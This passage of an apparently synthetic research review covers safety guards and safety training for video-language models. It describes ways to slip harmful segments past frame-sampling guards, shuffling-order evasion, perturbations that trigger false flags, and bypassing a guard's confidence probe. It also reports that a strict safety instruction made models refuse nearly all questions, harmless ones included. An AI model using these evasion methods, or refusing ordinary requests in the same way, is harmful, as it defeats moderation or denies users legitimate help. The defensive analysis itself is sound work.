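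Checking one frame every 4 seconds takes 30 frames and is guaranteed to find the segment. Thirty random frames would find it just 64% of the time, because some fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. Reaching a 95% chance takes 89 random frames.

Thirty frames is also the fewest a guard can check and be guaranteed to find the segment. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives kd/N as the general upper limit on the probability that a guard checking k of N frames finds a burst of d frames. At 30 frames per second, the two-minute video has 3,600 frames and the segment has 120, so the limit reaches 1 only at k = 30.

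The next table extends the calculation to longer videos. The last column assumes that the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, that its errors are independent, and that one flagged frame blocks a video.

| Video length | Hit rate of one random frame | Random frames for a 95% chance | Evenly spaced frames for a sure hit | Harmless videos blocked with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3.3% | 89 | 30 | 26% |
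| 10 minutes | 0.67% | 448 | 150 | 78% |
| 1 hour | 0.11% | 2,695 | 900 | more than 99.9% |
| 2 hours | 0.06% | 5,391 | 1,800 | more than 99.9% |

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. To block no more than 5% of harmless hour-long videos, a guard could wrongly flag only about one frame in 17,500. The actual limit is somewhat looser because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors. A guard could also be set to require several flagged frames before it blocks a video, but it would then miss short harmful segments.

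An attacker who knows the timing of fixed, evenly spaced checks can also fit a segment of just under 4 seconds between two of them. If the sequence starts at a random moment instead, the checks still catch every 4-second segment, and they catch a 2-second segment half the time wherever the attacker puts it.

The attack determines how much of the video the guard must check. In a jailbreak, a harmful frame matters only if the target model receives it, so the guard needs to check only the frames that the model's sampler selected. A research model that takes 32 frames would require 32 checks. A moderator who wants to know what an upload contains has to check the whole video, including the frames that the main model skips.

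### Harm that no single frame shows

A guard that checks the right frame can still misjudge it. Zhu and colleagues placed a small harmful clip in the corner of each video so that it appeared in every sampled frame. They then tested eleven frame-cleaning defences on videos that had already fooled LLaVA-Video-7B. With each defence, the model recognised the harm in at most 4% of the videos of each type. Across their tests, models detected pornography far more often than violence or crime, which are harder to recognise from a still picture. A dedicated image guard might do better than these general models.

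Sometimes the frames contain nothing to recognise. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, studied filters for AI-generated video and proved that a common type of frame check can't detect harm that depends on the order of events. The check gives every frame f_t of a video V a harm score s and blocks the video if the highest score exceeds a threshold:

b(V) = max over t of s(f_t)

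Shuffling a video's frames doesn't change the highest frame score, so the check gives the original and the shuffled version the same verdict. If it accepts a harmless shuffled version, it also accepts the harmful original. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, and neither does using a better image model that still judges each frame separately.

The proof would matter little if such videos were rare, so the researchers generated clips from a benchmark's prompts, many of which described harmful actions made up of innocent-looking steps. Their guard ran Q16, an image-safety classifier, on 8 of each clip's 97 frames. It passed 107 clips that a video-language model judged harmful. Checking all 97 frames caught 35 of these but missed the other 72. In a separate test on 29 clips of this kind, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 24% when judging one frame at a time.

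The researchers also asked 110 people to rate clips that had passed the guard. Each person saw only one form of presentation. The table shows how often their ratings were high enough to block a clip.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the right order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
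| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The eight stills did almost as well as the video. A guard could therefore recover much of the missing information by judging its sampled frames together, in order, without processing more frames.

However, a model that receives a whole clip doesn't necessarily use its order. X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text, gave 168 real action clips an average score of 0.2429 in the right order and 0.2430 after shuffling. A detector based on a video-language model distinguished harmful clips from their shuffled versions with an AUC of 0.74. That figure is probably too high, because the same model had helped select the clips. The researchers also didn't measure how many harmless videos the detector would block.

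They also tested the detector against an attacker who searched for prompts whose videos stayed harmful after shuffling. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.52, close to chance, but it also moved the harm into individual frames, where an image check could find it. Using both checks held the attacker's success rate to about 30%.

### Guardrails that read the whole video

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, fine-tuned InternVL2-8B, an open video-language model, to apply a written policy with six categories of harm. It works in four steps:

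1. A small network divides the video into events, and the sampler takes one frame from each.
2. The model encodes each rule in the policy separately, so that a rule's position in the list doesn't affect its weight.
3. For each rule, the model keeps the most relevant visual tokens and discards the rest.
4. It describes the video, states which rules the video breaks, and explains why.

The relevance of visual token j to rule i is its share of the attention scores a over all the rules:

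r(i, j) = a(i, j) / Σₖ a(k, j)

Discarding up to 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

SafeWatch's average accuracy on real-world videos was 72.6%, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers also ran image guards on uniformly sampled frames and combined each guard's flags across the frames. LlavaGuard-34B reached 20.1% and took 23.9 seconds per video, and Llama Guard 3 Vision reached 24.6% and took 4.5 seconds. SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds.

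SafeWatch had been trained on the same collection of videos and categories, so these results don't cleanly compare frames with clips. Accuracy here also requires naming the right category. When the task was only to decide whether a video breaks any rule, the area under the precision–recall curve was 90.1% for LlavaGuard and 98.8% for SafeWatch, where 100% is a perfect ranking. LlavaGuard, the image guard, evidently detected far more harm than its accuracy suggests.

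Sampling one frame per event could help with long videos. If the network detects a 4-second insert as a separate event, the insert gets a frame however long the video is. But a harmful picture that plays in the corner throughout the video doesn't create a new event, and one frame can't show the order of actions within an event.

Later guardrails cover more kinds of input. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained *OmniGuard*, a pair of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. Much larger models wrote the training explanations for text, images and video. OmniGuard can judge a video together with the user's question, which matters for jailbreaks that pair harmful footage with innocent wording. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers the same four kinds of input, was trained on 181,000 examples, and reasons before giving a verdict.

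### Accuracy, speed and false alarms

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does more computation on a video only when its first check is uncertain. SafeLens uses Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model than SafeWatch's, and reads at most one frame per second. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's hidden states and gives a probability for "safe" and for each of six other categories. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that category. Otherwise, another model captions every frame, and Qwen3-VL-2B reasons about the video, the captions and the probe's probabilities.

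Nahin and colleagues took their training data from SafeWatch's collection, in which they found many wrong labels. They estimated how each example affected the model's performance on a validation set, then kept 48,000 examples, about 2.4% of the collection.

SafeLens processed 535 AI-generated videos in an average of 1.76 seconds each. The reasoning stage alone would have taken 5.02 seconds per video, and Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, took 9.52. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven categories and the share of harmless videos each model flagged.

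| Model | Average accuracy | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 20.5% |
| SafeLens, probe only | 73.1% | 12.4% |
| OmniGuard-3B, fine-tuned for this policy | 67.7% | 64.8% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 11.5% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 47.5% | 14.7% |

SafeLens has the best average accuracy but flags more than twice as many harmless videos as SafeWatch or GPT-5.4. The reasoning stage raises accuracy by 3.6 points and the false alarm rate by eight points. If 100 of every 10,000 uploads to a platform were harmful, SafeLens would flag about 2,030 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Fine-tuned OmniGuard-3B has a respectable average accuracy but flags almost two-thirds of harmless videos.

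SafeWatch's result also depends on who ran the test. Over the six harmful categories, it averages 54.3% in Nahin and colleagues' figures, while its own paper reports 72.0% on AI-generated videos from the same collection.

The test videos average only 6.1 seconds, so they provide little evidence about finding a short segment in a long recording. With a lower confidence threshold, SafeLens reached 82.9% on real videos averaging 60 seconds. But Nahin and colleagues had used those validation videos to select the training data, so this isn't an independent test.

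### Attacks on the guard

The main experiments on SafeWatch and SafeLens use harmful videos that nobody had altered to fool the guard. OmniGuard's tests include Video-SafetyBench, but that benchmark's videos and questions were designed to get past the model that answers, not a separate guard.

Both designs have obvious targets. SafeWatch keeps visual tokens according to their relevance to a rule, and PoisonVID has shown that a perturbation can lower the relevance scores a sampler uses to choose frames. In SafeLens, an attacker would only need to make the probe classify a video as safe with high confidence, because the video would then skip the reasoning stage. The probe alone classified 67.4% of the validation videos, 94.9% of them correctly, but these figures don't measure its accuracy on videos made to mislead it.

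Attackers can also make guards flag harmless content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes image perturbations that do this while changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. When tested with prompts not used to build the perturbations, the attack made Llama Guard 3 Vision flag 78% to 81% of images, none of which it flagged without the attack. The experiment used still images, but a video guard that blocks on any flagged frame could be easier to exploit, because one perturbed frame could block an entire harmless video. The more frames the guard checks, the more likely it is to check the perturbed one.

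### Spending a limited checking budget

If a guard lacks the compute to examine everything closely, it needs a less compute-intensive way to choose what to examine. In their streaming study, Cao and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. They tested a generator that shows each part of a video, called a chunk, as soon as it is ready, so a guard can't withdraw harmful frames once viewers have seen them. A small network uses the generator's hidden states to score each chunk for risk. High-scoring chunks go to a more compute-intensive checker, which alone decides whether to stop the video.

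They ran 599 streams of 81 frames each.

| Method | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image check on every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Image check on risky chunks | 8.26 | 5.1 |
| Video model on risky chunks | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |

With nearly the same budget, choosing chunks by risk rather than at random reduced the harmful frames shown from 37.20 to 2.35. The reduction was larger in streams about three times as long, from 116.49 to 8.78. An attacker could raise the total shown in the shorter streams from 2.53 frames to 8.28 by resubmitting the same prompt and keeping whichever stream survived.

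Judging the chunk as a clip also helped. The image check let through 8.26 harmful frames on the same budget and took 2.46 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.32 for the video model. The comparison somewhat favours the video model, because its own classifications helped define which frames counted as harmful. On 70 streams labelled by people, risk-based checking with the video model still let through 3.1 harmful frames, compared with 39.1 when checking random chunks. The researchers don't give a matching figure for the image check.

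Judging clips sometimes worked less well than checking single images. For 509 prompts that never named the harm, an image check at two frames per second let through 2.08 harmful frames, while the video model run on risky chunks let through 3.26. The image check examined about twice as many frames, and most of the harm in these streams was visible in a single frame.

The guard must decode and encode an uploaded video's frames before it can score them, because there is no generator whose hidden states it could read with almost no extra computation. The first pass over a long video therefore takes significant computation, and any segment it skips never reaches the more accurate check.

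## Safety instructions and safety training for video, 2025 to 2026

A guard outside the model does not change how the model itself behaves. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* that their one-frame filter works around the weakness of video models without fixing it. Developers can instead try to make the model itself refuse harmful requests. They can put a safety instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, or they can train the model further, which changes its weights and takes more resources.

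### Instructions written for images

Liu and colleagues tested a short system prompt instruction to check the text or image thoroughly and reject dangerous, illegal or malicious content. They added it to three open models with 72 to 78 billion parameters and tested the models on the innocent questions from Video-SafetyBench and on four sets of image attacks. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

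| Test set | Success without instruction | Success with instruction | Average relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES (images) | 17.2% | 5.3% | 71% |
| FigStep (images) | 53.9% | 24.9% | 55% |
| JailbreakV (images) | 33.0% | 21.4% | 42% |
| MM-SafetyBench (images) | 65.8% | 50.1% | 24% |
| Video-SafetyBench | 74.2% | 65.1% | 13% |

The instruction helped least on video, but the gap looks smaller in percentage points. The success rate fell by 9 points on video, compared with 12 on HADES and JailbreakV, where it started much lower. The instruction mentions images, including images of text, but not video. The experiment therefore shows how well an instruction written for images works on video, and one written for video might work better.

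Wang, He and colleagues wrote a video-aware instruction that tells the model to treat video as a separate kind of input that needs strict scrutiny. They compared it with an image-oriented instruction from FigStep's developers, testing both against FigStep and against their own attack with reworded text frames.

| Attack | No instruction | Image-oriented | Video-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, one image | 24.3% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
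| FigStep, repeated image | 25.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Reworded frames | 38.8% | 35.6% | 26.3% |

The image-oriented instruction worked at least as well on the repeated image as on the single one, so the video format alone didn't make it fail. It failed against the reworded frames, but their variety may not be the only reason, because that attack also includes typed directions on how to answer, which compete with the system prompt.

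The percentages are consistent with a test of about 160 requests. If so, the video-aware instruction stopped 20 of the reworded attacks that had previously succeeded, while the image-oriented one stopped five, which could be chance.

### An instruction to refuse when in doubt

The instruction in *V-DEAL* had a far larger effect. Zhang and colleagues had found that models often recognise a video's harmful purpose but answer anyway, so they designed an instruction to connect this recognition to the response. They say it makes the model reason in words about the harmful visual evidence before deciding how to respond.

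The wording in their appendix is blunter. It tells the model to look at both the video and the question, treat a request as harmful if there is any realistic chance that an answer could enable harm, and refuse when unsure. It also forbids step-by-step instructions on any risky topic. It asks the model to base its decision on the video, but not to write out the evidence first, so much of the effect may come from the demand for caution.

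Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction, alone and with eight worked examples, on 2,510 harmful videos paired with innocent questions. The average attack success rate over six models fell from 48.33% to 0.80% with the instruction alone and to 0.09% with the examples added, though one model behaved very differently from the rest.

| Model and instruction | Harmful | Refusal | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
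| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 42.7% | 19.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruction | 0.3% | 36.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with examples | 0.3% | 26.2% | 73.5% |
| Other five models, none | 49.5% | 13.1% | 37.4% |
| Other five models, instruction | 0.9% | 90.2% | 8.9% |
| Other five models, with examples | less than 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.9% |

Without the examples, the other five models answered more than a third of the questions safely, without refusing. With the examples, they refused almost every question, including those they had previously answered safely. InternVideo2.5 refused all 2,510. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result is more encouraging, because most of its harmful answers became safe answers instead of refusals.

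The eight worked examples encourage refusal further, because the assistant declines in all of them. In one, the video shows someone opening a first aid kit, and the assistant refuses a harmful question, saying the request could enable self-harm. A model could easily learn from this example to refuse harmless questions about first aid kits too.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on harmless videos. They used XSTest, a set of text questions designed to expose over-refusal, only to find the refusal direction in the models' hidden states. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang, He and colleagues report results for their safety instructions on harmless requests.

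### Why the instructions gave such different results

The next table compares the results on models from one family. The last result for the multi-clip attack is for AdaShield, one of the two safety prompts that Kang and colleagues compared with their filter. Wang, He and colleagues don't name the model in their defence test, but the attack's success rate without a defence matches their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

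| Instruction | Attack | Model | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Innocent question | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | RJScore | 74.0% → 60.9% |
| AdaShield | Request written in four clips | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o-mini, top rating only | 80.3% → 73.5% |
| Wang, He and colleagues, video-aware | Reworded text frames | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (probably) | Llama Guard 3 | 38.8% → 26.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Innocent question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% → 0.3% |

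The choice of model can't explain most of the spread, since three of the four rows seem to involve the same model. Nor can the type of attack explain the difference between the first and last rows, because Zhang and colleagues' test set includes videos and innocent questions from Video-SafetyBench.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of the undefended attack on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 37.1% to 44.0%, and FigStep's rose from 25.7% to 36.1%. The near-zero rates for FigStep under the video-aware instruction may therefore be slightly too low. But judging error can't plausibly explain the drop from 60.9% to 0.3%, and most of the *V-DEAL* results consist mainly of refusals, which any judge can easily recognise.

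The strictness of the instruction is the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues told the models to reject dangerous content, so a model could still classify an innocent question as not dangerous. Zhang and colleagues told them to refuse if harm was at all realistic. Nobody has tried the strict instruction against the reworded frames, so it is unclear whether it would do as well there. A fair comparison would test all the instructions against the same attacks with one judge, and include harmless videos that resemble the harmful ones.

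### Training on descriptions of videos

Training could teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of video better than a blanket instruction does, but it needs many examples of good and bad answers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVID*, generated about 350,000 of them with other models. They argue that safety training on text and still images doesn't carry over well enough to video, and use written descriptions to bridge the gap:

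1. They selected 12,377 videos from a public collection, covering 30 kinds of scene.
2. Three video-language models described each video, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions and removed apparent errors.
3. For each video and type of safety failure, Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote three questions likely to provoke that failure and kept the best.
4. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a model with known safety weaknesses, answered from the video itself. Its answer became the "rejected" one.
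5. GPT-4 wrote the "chosen" answer from the description and a set of safety guidelines, which told it to explain risks and suggest safer alternatives instead of simply refusing.

Each pair of answers trains the model through direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a video v, a question q, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c) ) − log( π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r) ) ] )

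π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y for that video and question, π_ref(y) is the probability before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so the input to σ is 0, its output is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

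The constant β determines how much the model's probabilities must change. With the value used here, 0.1, σ reaches 0.9 only when the quantity in square brackets reaches 22, which means the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of about 3.6 billion. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, a pair of 200-token answers can reach this factor with a change of only about 6% in the probability of each token.

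GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and LLaVA-NeXT-Video wrote the rejected ones, so the two sets differ in more than safety. LLaVA-NeXT-Video answers 54% of similar questions safely, so many of the rejected answers were probably safe but less useful. The training may therefore teach GPT-4's style of answering along with its judgement.

### What SafeVid improved

Wang, Song and colleagues trained two models and used GPT-4o to judge whether the models' answers were safe. For the video tests, they generated 1,380 new questions automatically, then had people rewrite each one to better hide its harmful intent. The table gives the share of safe answers before and after training.

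| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Video, automatic questions | 54.0% → 96.4% | 77.0% → 95.9% |
| Video, rewritten questions | 46.2% → 85.9% | 59.8% → 89.8% |
| Images with text, MM-SafetyBench | 42.0% → 74.3% | 68.2% → 81.9% |
| Images, miniJailBreakV-28K | 30.4% → 51.1% | 66.1% → 91.8% |
| Text, HarmEval | 74.7% → 94.0% | 86.2% → 94.6% |
| Text, StrongReject | 1.0% → 22.7% | 77.3% → 99.7% |

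The training on video also improved safety on images and text, although LLaVA-NeXT-Video remained very weak against the jailbreaks in StrongReject. On the rewritten video questions, both trained models came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 88.9%. But the test questions came from much the same process as the training questions, so they favour the trained models. Their harmful intent also lies mainly in the question, unlike that of the innocent questions in Video-SafetyBench. Wang, Song and colleagues didn't test the trained models on that benchmark.

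They report a "helpful rate" as evidence against over-refusal and define it as the model's ability to give useful answers to harmless questions. Judging by the published figures, however, the rate is evidently the share of safe answers that were also helpful. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, the original LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave three safe answers and had a helpful rate of 66.67%, which is two out of three. The other models' rates follow the same pattern. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 100% after training means that its safe answers offered more than a bare refusal, which was the aim of the guidelines, but it doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests.

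MMBench-Video, a test of ordinary video questions, is better evidence. The average reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 1.31 to 1.24 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average perception score rose from 0.98 to 1.11 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and fell from 1.31 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These perception averages include a score for avoiding hallucination (claims about things the video doesn't show), which improved greatly in both models. Without it, perception fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 1.27 to 1.10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models still answer ordinary questions, though somewhat less well. These questions don't resemble dangerous ones, so the test doesn't measure over-refusal where it is most likely.

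The method also depends on the written descriptions. If all three models that describe the video miss a brief harmful scene, GPT-4 cannot mention it in the chosen answer. Wang, Song and colleagues acknowledge that subtle visual or temporal dangers may be hard to capture in text.

### Training without videos

Text-only safety training requires far fewer resources. In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much it protects a video model. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,000 text examples, two-thirds of them harmful, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce approved answers.

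Their own method, SEA, adds synthetic visual input to the same text. For each example, it starts with the encoder's output for a blank video and adjusts those numbers by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the model describes the "video" as showing the harmful activity or product. The training pairs the result with a question that no longer names the harm and the original safe answer. This resembles a white-box attack, except that it changes the encoder's output instead of the pixels and is used to train the model.

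Each example takes about 20 seconds to optimise on one consumer graphics card. The optimisation succeeded for 94% of examples, but when the researchers reworded the question about what the input showed, only 70% of the answers contained the intended content. The method evidently works even though the examples are imperfect substitutes for real video.

The researchers tested the trained models on VA-SafetyBench, which pairs questions that don't name the harm with generated five-second videos, written words, or both. The table gives attack success rates.

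| Training | Typed harmful request | Generated video | Words in video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 64.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| Text only, supervised | 4.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Text only, DPO | 2.8% | 3.7% | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| SEA, supervised | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SEA, DPO | 1.8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% |

The top row is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 20.2%, 40.7% and 71.1% for the same untrained model on the three video tests. Even with the lower figures, text-only training removed most of the successful attacks. Supervised SEA removed nearly all of the rest. SEA with DPO did nearly as well on generated video, but attacks with words in the video still succeeded almost half as often as after text-only DPO. Either kind of training lowered scores on MVBench, a general test of video understanding, by at most two points.

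Zhang and colleagues tested their instruction on the same model and benchmark and got 0.14% without examples, compared with the published average of 0.34% for supervised SEA. The difference is negligible, so an instruction alone can match training on this test. Such a small gap also makes the test a poor way to compare strong defences, particularly since neither team measured how often the model refused harmless videos.

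### Whether safety carries over to video

These results suggest that safety learned from text or images partly carries over to video. Text-only training protected Qwen2-VL-7B against most of the short video attacks in VA-SafetyBench, and an image-oriented instruction worked on a repeated image. But after text-only training, attacks with words in the video still succeeded about three times as often as attacks with a generated scene, and the image-oriented instruction had little effect on the reworded frames. Some of the benefit may also come from the models refusing more often in general, which these tests can't separate from better judgement.

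Over-refusal is still a problem in text models, even though they have had far more safety training than video models. *Suan* (2026) lists it, along with lower answer quality, among the open challenges of preference-based safety training. For video, Pan and colleagues found the same gap between recognition and refusal as *V-DEAL* did, and proposed "decision-aligned" defences in November 2026. A defence that closed this gap without increasing over-refusal would be a real advance.

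### Long videos and attackers who know the defence

None of these studies tested safety on long videos. Liu and colleagues used ten-second videos, Wang, He and colleagues used four frames, and Zhang and colleagues used eight. Lu and colleagues used long videos only to test ordinary ability, and supervised SEA scored 45.3%, compared with 45.4% for the original model. This shows that the training preserved the model's ability to answer questions about long videos, but the test did not measure whether the model refuses harmful ones.

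A long video could weaken these defences in two ways. An instruction of a few hundred words might have less influence when hundreds of thousands of visual tokens follow it, which would be easy to test. Neither an instruction nor training can make a model act on a frame that the sampler skipped, so making the model more willing to refuse doesn't help a moderator find a scene hidden in those frames.

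None of the tests used an attacker who adapted to the defence. The people who rewrote SafeVid's questions tried to make them harder, but they didn't search for questions that defeat the trained models. An attacker who knows the *V-DEAL* instruction could try many videos and wordings until the model judged one harmless, much as TempJail searched for successful subtitle timings. The near-zero success rates apply only to attacks that were not designed to get around the instruction.

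SafeVid and SEA also don't address pixel perturbations. SafeVid's training left the visual encoder unchanged, and SEA's bypasses it, so neither makes the encoder harder to mislead. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes image methods that combine DPO with adversarial training, including one that updates the encoder itself. The same approach could work on video, but it would take much more compute.
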